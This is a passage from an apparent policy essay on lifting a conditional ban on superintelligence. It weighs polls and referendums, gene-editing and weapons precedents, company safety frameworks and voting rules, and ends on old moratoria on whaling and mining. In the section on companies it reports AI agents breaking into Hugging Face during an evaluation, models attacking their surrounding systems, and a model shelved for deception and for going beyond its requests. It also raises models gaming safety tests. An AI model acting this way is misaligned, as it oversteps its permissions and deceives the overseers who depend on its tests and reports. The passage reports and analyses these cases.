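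Within one country, a referendum is the most direct measure of public buy-in. In 1978 Austria held one on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, the completed plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent voted against, and the plant has never run. So a public can refuse a technology that is ready to use. But the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some people probably voted against him rather than nuclear power. The result was also so close that a narrow win for the other side would hardly have shown strong buy-in.

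Elections are a poorer measure, because one vote has to cover every issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a June poll of 3,008 registered American voters. About 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A party could win on the cost of housing and then claim a mandate for superintelligence that few of its voters had thought about.

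A citizens' assembly avoids this by choosing people by lot and giving them weeks of evidence and argument before asking what they think. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. In the assembly, 64 per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66 per cent of voters later agreed to remove the constitutional ban. These were different questions, so the results are only roughly comparable. An assembly alone can't supply buy-in, because the millions of people outside it haven't agreed to anything. Ireland's sequence of an assembly followed by a referendum may be the best model for a single country.

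### What the polls measure

Campaigners have mostly relied on opinion polls. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

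| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The widely quoted figure of 64 per cent adds the first two rows together. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 64 per cent as people who want superintelligence either delayed "until it is proven safe and controllable" or never developed. The press release left out the second group and reported that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-authored, also omits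 the "never" group. The omission matters because nearly half of the 64 per cent rejected the Statement's central idea, that the prohibition could one day end. Only about a third of the sample chose the conditional position.

The press release's other two headline figures also need some care. It gives 5 per cent as the share who support "the current status quo of unregulated development", but that group wanted development "as quickly as possible". About another 11 per cent preferred normal business processes, which some people would also call the status quo. When Max Tegmark says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race", he counts those people, and everyone who was unsure, as opponents of a race. The 73 per cent who backed robust regulation were responding to a proposal for "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12 per cent opposed. Separately, 64 per cent supported an immediate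 pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so many people evidently supported both.

The Institute polled Americans, although Aguirre said at the launch that it had asked humanity. Their answers suggest that the second condition would be hard to meet. If scientists reached a consensus and everyone who was waiting for proof of safety accepted it, support would rise to about 50 per cent. Adding everyone with an ambiguous view would bring it to 66 per cent, just short of two-thirds. A three-quarters majority would be impossible unless some of those who said "never" changed their minds. They might, since telling a pollster "never" doesn't commit them to anything, and they may feel differently once they can see what they would be giving up.

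The poll offers little evidence that people become more accepting of superintelligence as they learn more about AI. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is safe or never built, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and resist shutdown, so a high score partly reflects familiarity with its more alarming abilities. People who called themselves experts or used AI daily were more willing to go ahead.

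An independent poll a year later found less support for stopping. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, people chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The gap between the Institute's 64 per cent and Quinnipiac's 30 per cent does not show that opinion changed, because the questions covered different systems and the Institute's respondents could support both a pause and regulation, whereas Quinnipiac's had to pick one answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that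 64 per cent thought so, a much milder opinion than the one held by 64 per cent in the Institute's poll.

Public support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban. A government that imposed strict standards could cite the 21 per cent as evidence of public buy-in, while campaigners could cite the 82 per cent as evidence that the public had not agreed. To find out whether the condition is met, a pollster would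 have to ask people whether they would want superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe.

### Heritable gene editing

Scientists have set a condition like this before. In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. A technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place, and earlier that year a Chinese team had used it to edit human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The summit's hardest question was whether doctors should ever edit eggs, sperm or embryos to make children, who could pass the change on to their descendants.

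In Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, the organising committee said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee's reasons, also set out in National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, included its duty to future generations and the risk that edited genes would be hard to remove and would spread across borders. Supporters of the consent argument could give much the same reasons for superintelligence.

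The committee asked for consensus on each proposed application. A society could therefore accept an edit that prevents a fatal disease and refuse one that makes children taller. Partial approval of superintelligence would be much harder, because one system could do almost anything. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes the committee's conclusion that no proposed use met the criteria yet, but that the question "should be revisited on a regular basis". The 2025 Statement does not call for regular reviews.

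People disagreed about what to call the 2015 position, as they would about the Statement ten years later. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported that the leaders had not called for a ban or a moratorium, though they considered it irresponsible to proceed before both conditions held. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the organisers had not designed the summit to produce a consensus even among its participants. The committee also had not explained how a whole society would reach one.

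Later bodies kept the safety condition but mostly weakened the requirement for public buy-in. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies set out strict criteria under which trials might go ahead. It wanted continuing public participation but no longer required broad societal consensus.

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. He had met neither of the 2015 conditions. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

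In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers recalled the earlier judgement that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible. They condemned He Jiankui's work and thought the risks still too great for trials, but they also thought it was time to define a path towards them. Their criteria for taking that path included attention to effects on society but did not include society's agreement.

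The births led other scientists to ask again for the stronger condition of 2015. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use only if, among other things, there was broad societal consensus at home. Each nation would decide for itself, even though edited genes would cross borders.

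In 2020 an international commission of the American and British academies asked for "extensive societal dialogue", rather than consensus, before any country decided whether to allow heritable editing. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called the practice "unacceptable at this time" and public debate important, but they did not restore the consensus requirement. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. By then, American start-ups were raising money to work on editing embryos.

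Over ten years, the demand for society's agreement mostly became a demand for discussion, which can be met by holding enough meetings. The committees may have had a good reason for the change, since they were trying to write rules that regulators could apply and nobody had told them how to recognise a consensus. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in" either, so officials who had to apply it might well replace it with a consultation. Heritable editing has never met the safety condition, so its history does not show whether a consent condition would restrain anyone once a technology was safe.

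### Public conscience in the laws of war

Campaigners against killer robots appeal to the public for the opposite purpose. They use the Martens Clause, a rule that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of people under military occupation. Where no treaty covers a case, the modern version still protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

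Lawyers disagree about its force. Some read it only as a reminder that an act is not automatically lawful because no treaty forbids it. Others think it can make a weapon illegal by itself, and a third group uses it to interpret unclear rules. In a 2018 report calling for a pre-emptive ban, Human Rights Watch argued that states must at least consider humanity and public conscience when they assess a new weapon, and that autonomous weapons offend against both. Critics of blinding lasers had used similar language in the 1990s, and states banned those weapons in 1995.

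Under the Martens Clause, public opposition is a reason to start a prohibition, whereas the Statement requires public support to end one. The difference is clearest when opinion is divided. If 45 per cent of people objected to a weapon, 45 per cent accepted it and the rest were unsure, it would be hard to argue that the public conscience condemned it. The same division over superintelligence would keep the Statement's prohibition in force.

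A change in public opinion would also affect the two prohibitions differently. The drone experiment described earlier suggests that many people would accept autonomous weapons that spared more civilians. If they did, Human Rights Watch would lose part of its case but could still rely on the principles of humanity. A permanent treaty would remain in force. A similar change of mind about superintelligence would satisfy one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition on it.

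Human Rights Watch does not think polls alone can measure public conscience, because the answers depend on the questions asked and people may answer without thinking about morality. It also counts the views of governments and of experts who have studied the subject. This guards against hasty answers, but it gives extra weight to people who write open letters, many of whom are campaigners. Buy-in is a looser standard than conscience, because someone who accepted superintelligence in return for a yearly payment would have bought in even if they thought it was wrong.

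### Persuasion by the technology itself

Companies that want to build superintelligence have an interest in persuading the public to accept it, and AI now gives them an unusually good way to do it. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that their AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debating champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they tell a researcher.

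Persuasion alone does not invalidate consent. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing a doctor's good reasons has validly consented. But the doctor must not lie or hide the risks, and we would worry if the doctor's fee depended on the answer and the patient had no second opinion. A developer whose chatbot discussed superintelligence with hundreds of millions of users would be in that doctor's position. The chatbot could sway users without lying, by selecting true points to suit each one. Every poll might then show "strong buy-in" from a public that had not heard the best case against superintelligence.

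Opponents can use the same systems to persuade the public, but the outcome would depend mostly on which side could reach more people, and the developers own the most popular systems. A law could forbid developers to let their products generate arguments for lifting the prohibition, although it would be difficult to say when an answer to a user's question becomes an argument. Governments could also require public support to last for several years, or ask a citizens' assembly to hear both sides from human witnesses. These precautions would make consent harder to manufacture, but they would also delay lifting the prohibition when the public sincerely wanted it lifted.

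## Who would decide that the conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific agreement and public acceptance, but does not say who would judge whether they are met. Governments would have to believe that judgment. The candidates are the companies themselves, a national regulator, a treaty body and a scientific panel. They have different knowledge and interests, and a disagreement among members would have different results in each.

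### Companies

AI companies know the most about their own models, and they already decide for themselves when to halt. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

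One criterion was a clear policy to put development on hold until safeguards were good enough. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent:

- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest danger level, but did not address withdrawing models already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had released.
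- Meta committed to stopping if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model might excuse its own.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. They graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. They also disclosed a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

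Anthropic later dropped the commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

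Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models, those that could automate AI research, in only two situations. In one, all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. In the other, it is clearly ahead, and the delay lasts until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the second kind of delay by catching up, even if safety had not improved. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision together, and there appears to be no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

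Safety researchers argued about this weakness in 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP). In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2023), thought that anyone who wanted a pause must have a condition for ending it in mind and should press companies to adopt that condition. He expected companies to agree more readily to give up future profits than present ones, and he thought governments could later turn the policies into law.

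A commenter with the user name "aaguirre" replied that a company pausing "until" it believes things are safe faces the "exact same competitive pressures that are driving scaling now". Those pressures discourage it from pausing and encourage it to resume quickly. The commenter is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, since the comment explains what the Institute was asking for in its 2023 letter. The commenter wanted developers to satisfy outside organisations, and objected to any presumption that a pause would be temporary.

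Hubinger and Aguirre were both partly right. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as Hubinger had hoped. But California fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, and it is hard to show that a company has done so if it promised only that it "may" pause. Anthropic's rewrite of its framework is the kind of retreat under competition that Aguirre warned about.

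OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a better test than any document. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some for a new model called Astra, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra. Aguirre had objected to this presumption of eventual release.

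On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" danger level for cyberattacks and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had evidence for the second claim from tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. The previous model tried to attack 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). The company had defined the danger level, run most of the tests and decided that the results were satisfactory.

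Later that month, OpenAI itself decided that one of its models was not safe enough to release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

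This is good evidence that a company can give up a valuable product on safety grounds, but weaker evidence that a company could be trusted to judge whether the Statement's conditions are met. OpenAI had already trained the model when it made the decision, and it kept working on the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Under the Statement, whoever judged the conditions would have to stop a whole line of development, perhaps for decades, and a company that did this to itself might not survive.

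On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, holding back its next model for six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some news outlets reported a delay to the model's release, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay to its training. The difference matters because a company can still use an unreleased model internally.

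Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently don't punish every pause, which slightly weakens Aguirre's objection. But six weeks is probably too short for a rival to take the lead, and investors might react less favorably to a six-year pause.

### A national regulator

Some companies also want an outside judge. Anthropic wrote in its policy that third parties overseeing all frontier developers would probably be best placed to decide whose safety arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training.

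In the debate hosted by Shapira, Max Tegmark said that the experts in his licensing scheme should be people "who don't have money on the line". They would approve a system if it was a net gain for the American people. They could demand test results that a company would never publish, and they would not lose customers by refusing approval.

It may be hard to find enough of these experts, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies and own shares in them. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports suggest what independence would require. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there, and its income should not depend entirely on AI companies. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations do this work. It also chooses the reviewers itself,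 although it has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, the power to approve the choice (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can criticise a decision in public but can't overturn it.

Dean Ball worried less about finding honest experts than about threatened industries using the regulator as a "cudgel". He thought the regulator would need either very broad powers or very narrow ones, and he doubted that democratic politics would keep them narrow. An association of lawyers, for example, might oppose a cheap legal AI on safety grounds when its members really feared for their fees. Large AI companies could also benefit, since they can afford an approval process that would ruin a start-up.

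Ball's fear applies most to an agency that licenses every powerful system. A regulator that only decided whether to lift a ban on superintelligence would have fewer favours to grant. But under the Statement's second condition, the public may refuse superintelligence because people will lose their jobs to it. Protecting the lawyers' fees would then be a legitimate reason to keep the ban, and Ball would be objecting to the condition more than to the regulator.

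For ordinary harms, Ball would rather rely on courts to make reckless companies pay afterwards. He conceded that this fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, as it might if someone used an AI to help create a pandemic. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay "if we're all extinct". Even short of extinction, a court can't decide beforehand whether a system is safe enough to build.

A regulator can act even when its experts are divided, because officials can overrule them. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against accepting the main trial as evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. An AI regulator that worked the same way could lift the ban even if most of its scientists objected. If the president could appoint and dismiss the regulator's head, the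 president might in effect make the decision.

### A council of two governments

A national regulator's decisions apply only in its own country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an international technical body whose inspectors could see the code and data for every training run above the lower threshold. The body would therefore know much more than outside scientists do about what developers in different countries were building. The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would oversee the body, set policy, approve the budget, appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, and authorise inspections of suspicious sites. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

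No article makes anyone responsible for judging whether the conditions for lifting the restrictions have been met. But only the Council can loosen the restrictions permanently, so in practice the United States and China would decide. Both have leading AI companies, and each fears the other's. Either government might privately think superintelligence was safe but still withhold its consent to win a concession on trade. Together, the two could lift the restrictions even if every other country objected.

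The Council could invite some of those other countries to join its debates and read sensitive information, but they couldn't vote unless it admitted them as members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues don't expect it to sign because of its disputed status. They suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear technology. It would then have to obey restrictions on its most important industry without any say in when they ended.

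The Council has so few members so that it can act quickly. Each member has a veto, so a Council of twenty would find it much harder to tighten a limit after a dangerous discovery. This is a good argument for a small Council when tightening limits, but a weaker one when lifting them, which nobody should need to do in a hurry. The Council is also poorly suited to judging public buy-in, because one of its two governments does not hold competitive national elections.

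### Two scientific panels

Scientists seem the obvious people to judge whether a scientific consensus exists. Governments have set up two international panels on AI, but neither was meant to judge whether the Statement's conditions are met.

The first produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about 100 experts contribute. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. The report summarises the evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them, and does not recommend policies. The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second, in February 2026.

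The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to publish a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

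If scientists came to broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe, either panel could report that agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something similar in 2021, calling it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. But neither AI panel could recommend that governments lift a ban, and a panel's finding would have no legal force unless a treaty gave it that force.

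Critics would also question the panels' independence. Bengio signed the Statement, so a company that wanted the ban lifted could object that he was judging a condition he had helped demand. Campaigners could object to any member with industry funding. Both panels depend mainly on published research, while the companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models. Scientists have no special authority on public buy-in, so a parliament or a referendum would have to settle that condition separately.

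One advantage of a panel that writes reports is that it doesn't have to resolve its disagreements. If its members are divided, they can describe both views, and under the Statement's wording such a report would be enough to keep the prohibition in force. Governments that wanted a definite answer would have to make the panel vote.

### The same vote under different rules

Suppose a treaty gives the decision to a panel of 40 members, the same size as the UN's scientific panel on AI. After reading the evidence, 24 members think that superintelligence will be safe and 16 do not. If the default is "halt", the prohibition stays unless enough members vote to lift it, whereas if the default is "proceed", it ends unless enough vote to keep it.

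| Rule | Votes needed | Default "halt": 24 vote to lift | Default "proceed": 16 vote to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | Prohibition ends | Prohibition ends |
| Three-quarters majority | 30 | Prohibition stays | Prohibition ends |
| Unanimity | 40 | Prohibition stays | Prohibition ends |

If the 40-member panel decides by simple majority, the default applies only when the vote splits 20 to 20. Under a three-quarters majority, which the International Whaling Commission uses for its catch limits, the default applies whenever between 11 and 29 members think superintelligence is safe. Under unanimity, which resembles the CCW's consensus rule, it applies unless all 40 members agree.

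A demanding voting rule is therefore cautious only if the default is cautious too. Suppose the evidence gets worse and only 12 members still think superintelligence is safe. With a three-quarters rule and a default of "proceed", the 28 who think it unsafe are two votes short of the 30 needed to keep the prohibition, so it ends although 70 per cent of the panel wanted to keep it.

Abstentions can matter as much. In the vote of 24 to 16, with a three-quarters rule and a default of "halt", 8 of the 16 doubters might abstain because they are unsure. The prohibition would then stay if the rule counts all 40 members, because 24 is 60 per cent of them, but end if it counts only the 32 votes cast, because 24 is exactly three-quarters of those.

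Governments would also try to influence who sat on the panel. With a three-quarters rule and a default of "halt", 11 members could keep the prohibition in place. Under the UN's limit of two members per nationality, a government would need people from at least five other countries to fill those 11 seats. If decisions had to be unanimous, a single member could hold up a decision for the whole world out of stubbornness or for a bribe.

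A large panel is good at cancelling out individual mistakes when its members judge independently. If a system is dangerous, and each of the 40 members independently has a 30 per cent chance of judging it safe, a majority will get it wrong only about once in 400 times. But the members would not be independent, because they would all be reading the same test results. If a model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, most of them could be wrong together, and raising the threshold from 21 votes to 30 would give little protection.

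### The judge a permanent ban needs

The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would never require anyone to rule that autonomous weapons had become safe, but someone would still have to decide whether the treaty covered a particular weapon and whether its users had enough control over it.

States have usually kept such decisions for themselves. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not a laser that measures distances and sometimes blinds people by accident. The state that built the laser knows best what its designers intended, and no international body checks its answer. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to review the legality of their own new weapons, which gives an army much the same conflict of interest as a company judging its own AI model.

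Autonomous weapons would be harder to classify than lasers, because the difference between an autonomous weapon and an operator-controlled one may be entirely in the software. An update could allow a drone that needed an operator's approval for every strike to choose its own targets, and an inspector who examined only the aircraft could not tell which version it was running. The ban on targeting people would also produce disputes. If a drone's sensors search for rifles, its owner could call it a weapon against equipment, although somebody would usually be holding the rifle.

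Meaningful human control is a matter of degree, so it would probably be the hardest condition to judge. Operators may understand quite well what a weapon will do if they confine it to one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes, but they might have no idea what it would do in a city over a whole day. Whoever judged the weapon would need to know how an army planned to use it as well as how it worked, and armies keep both secret. States could create an inspectorate like the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, but they would have to let it see their code and some of their tactics. Without one, each state would presumably approve its own weapons and, in disputed cases, go ahead by default.

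Both prohibitions need someone to decide what they cover, but a prohibition on superintelligence also needs someone to decide when the danger has passed. A mistake in that second decision would be far more serious. If a panel wrongly decided that superintelligence was safe, the whole prohibition would end, and there might be no chance to restore it. An inspector who wrongly approves a drone lets that one drone into service, but the treaty still covers every other weapon and a later ruling can correct the error. The weapons treaty is more at risk of weakening gradually, because armies would ask for rulings about human control year after year, and enough lenient ones could leave very little prohibited.

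## How earlier conditional moratoria ended

Governments have several times ordered an industry to stop until some condition is met. Four of these moratoria, on whaling, nuclear reactors, metal mining and fracking, are old enough to judge by their results. So far, evidence that the condition was met has not ended any of them.

### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that regulates whaling, voted to stop commercial hunting. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The Commission promised to keep this under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision".

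The date in this text is a deadline for a study, which does not have to reach any particular result. Member governments decide what follows from it, and the limits stay at zero unless three-quarters of the votes cast favor changing them.

The same rule applied in 1982, when 25 members voted for the moratorium, seven voted against and five abstained. The votes in favour made up 78 per cent of the votes cast but 68 per cent of the members present, so the moratorium would have failed if abstentions had counted.

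A government that objects to the whaling moratorium in time is exempt from it. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its objections in 1987 and 1988 under American pressure. Norway never withdrew its objection and has hunted whales commercially since 1993.

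The Commission's Scientific Committee completed its work, but late. By 1990 it had assessed only a few populations. It then finished the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a catch limit from past catches and surveys of how many whales are left. Less certain surveys lead to lower limits, and a population below 54 per cent of its original size gets a limit of zero. The committee tested the formula in simulations of a century of whaling, some with deliberately faulty data.

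The Commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the Commission accepted it but decided not to use it until members had agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. They negotiated over that system for more than a decade and then gave up.

Whaling countries say the condition was met long ago. The Commission has a tested method, some minke whale populations are large, and the treaty's preamble includes the "orderly development of the whaling industry" among its aims. They argue that a promise to consider other catch limits means little if no scientific advice could ever lead to one.

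Their opponents reply that the Commission promised only to consider new catch limits. They add that a safe limit protects whales only if someone checks the catch, and they can point to the Soviet fleets, which hid about 180,000 kills. Many of them also think that killing whales is wrong or cruel, an objection that no method of counting whales could answer. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the 1982 vote, alongside scientific uncertainty.

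The whaling countries are probably right about the science, but the text of the whaling moratorium never made scientific evidence enough to require lifting it. Many members of the International Whaling Commission also had a second condition in mind that nobody wrote down. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence at least states both of its conditions, though it would also let governments keep the prohibition after both are met.

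In 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission set new catch limits for abundant whale populations, and lost by 41 votes to 27. The members also adopted a declaration that the Commission's purpose was now to conserve whales. That December Japan announced that it would leave, saying the Commission had failed in its duty to promote sustainable hunting. Japan had hunted in the Antarctic and the North Pacific under the treaty's exemption for research. When it left, it gave up the Antarctic hunts, and since July 2019 it has run openly commercial hunts in its own North Pacific waters.

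Neither side in that vote came close to the 51 votes out of 68 needed to change the rules. If the moratorium had lapsed every few years unless three-quarters of members renewed it, those 27 votes could have ended it.

The position was much the same in 2026. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries brought a draft resolution setting out a path back to commercial whaling to the Commission's autumn meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. Grenada withdrew it on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which also needs three-quarters of the votes, failed again. Williams (2026), in *Iceland towards ban on whaling*, reports that the government of Iceland, one of the last three countries that hunt whales commercially, plans to introduce a permanent ban in February 2027.

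### New reactors in California

California's condition is more exact. A 1976 law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, bars the state from approving a new nuclear power station until its Energy Commission finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the US government has approved it. The commission must then report to the state legislature, which can reject the finding. A companion section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, has a similar condition about reprocessing used fuel. Officials may keep handling applications in the meantime, but nobody may start building.

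The Energy Commission looked for such a technology in 1978 and found none. Utilities challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it on economic grounds in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate reactors' radiation safety, but a state may decide that reactors are a bad investment, and a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might be one.

No power company can meet this condition by itself, because it depends on the federal government. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for the waste in 1987, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010 after years of opposition from the state. Engineers in Finland have since dug a deep repository for used fuel. That is fairly good evidence that disposal is possible, but it doesn't meet California's condition without U.S. federal approval.

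The law also exempted the reactors that California already had or was building. Those at Diablo Canyon still run, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep them open until 2030. Every year they produce more of the waste whose disposal is the reason the state refuses new reactors. An AI treaty that banned new models but let companies keep running existing ones would have a similar gap.

California's ban on new nuclear plants was still in force in April 2026, when the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, called for its repeal in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026). Similar laws elsewhere have ended by repeal. Wisconsin had such a law until 2016, when its legislature dropped the waste-disposal condition although the country still had no permanent site for the waste.

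### Metal-sulfide mining in Wisconsin

A year later Wisconsin did the same with a condition on mining. Much of the world's copper and zinc comes from sulfide ores, which can form sulfuric acid when miners expose them to air and water. The acid dissolves heavy metals and carries them into streams, sometimes for centuries after a mine closes.

Wisconsin's "prove it first" law of April 1998 required a company that wanted to mine sulfide ore to point to mines that had not polluted water (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998). One mining operation in the United States or Canada must have run for at least ten years without polluting ground or surface water, and one must have been closed for at least ten years without polluting it. Both had to be in ore capable of producing acid. The state's Department of Natural Resources verified the information the applicant supplied and could issue a permit only if it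 was satisfied that both conditions were met.

The law passed the state senate by 29 votes to 3 and the assembly by 91 to 6, according to *History and background* by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The group complains that the department softened the law by letting a different mine pass each of the two tests. It thinks legislators clearly meant a single mine to pass both.

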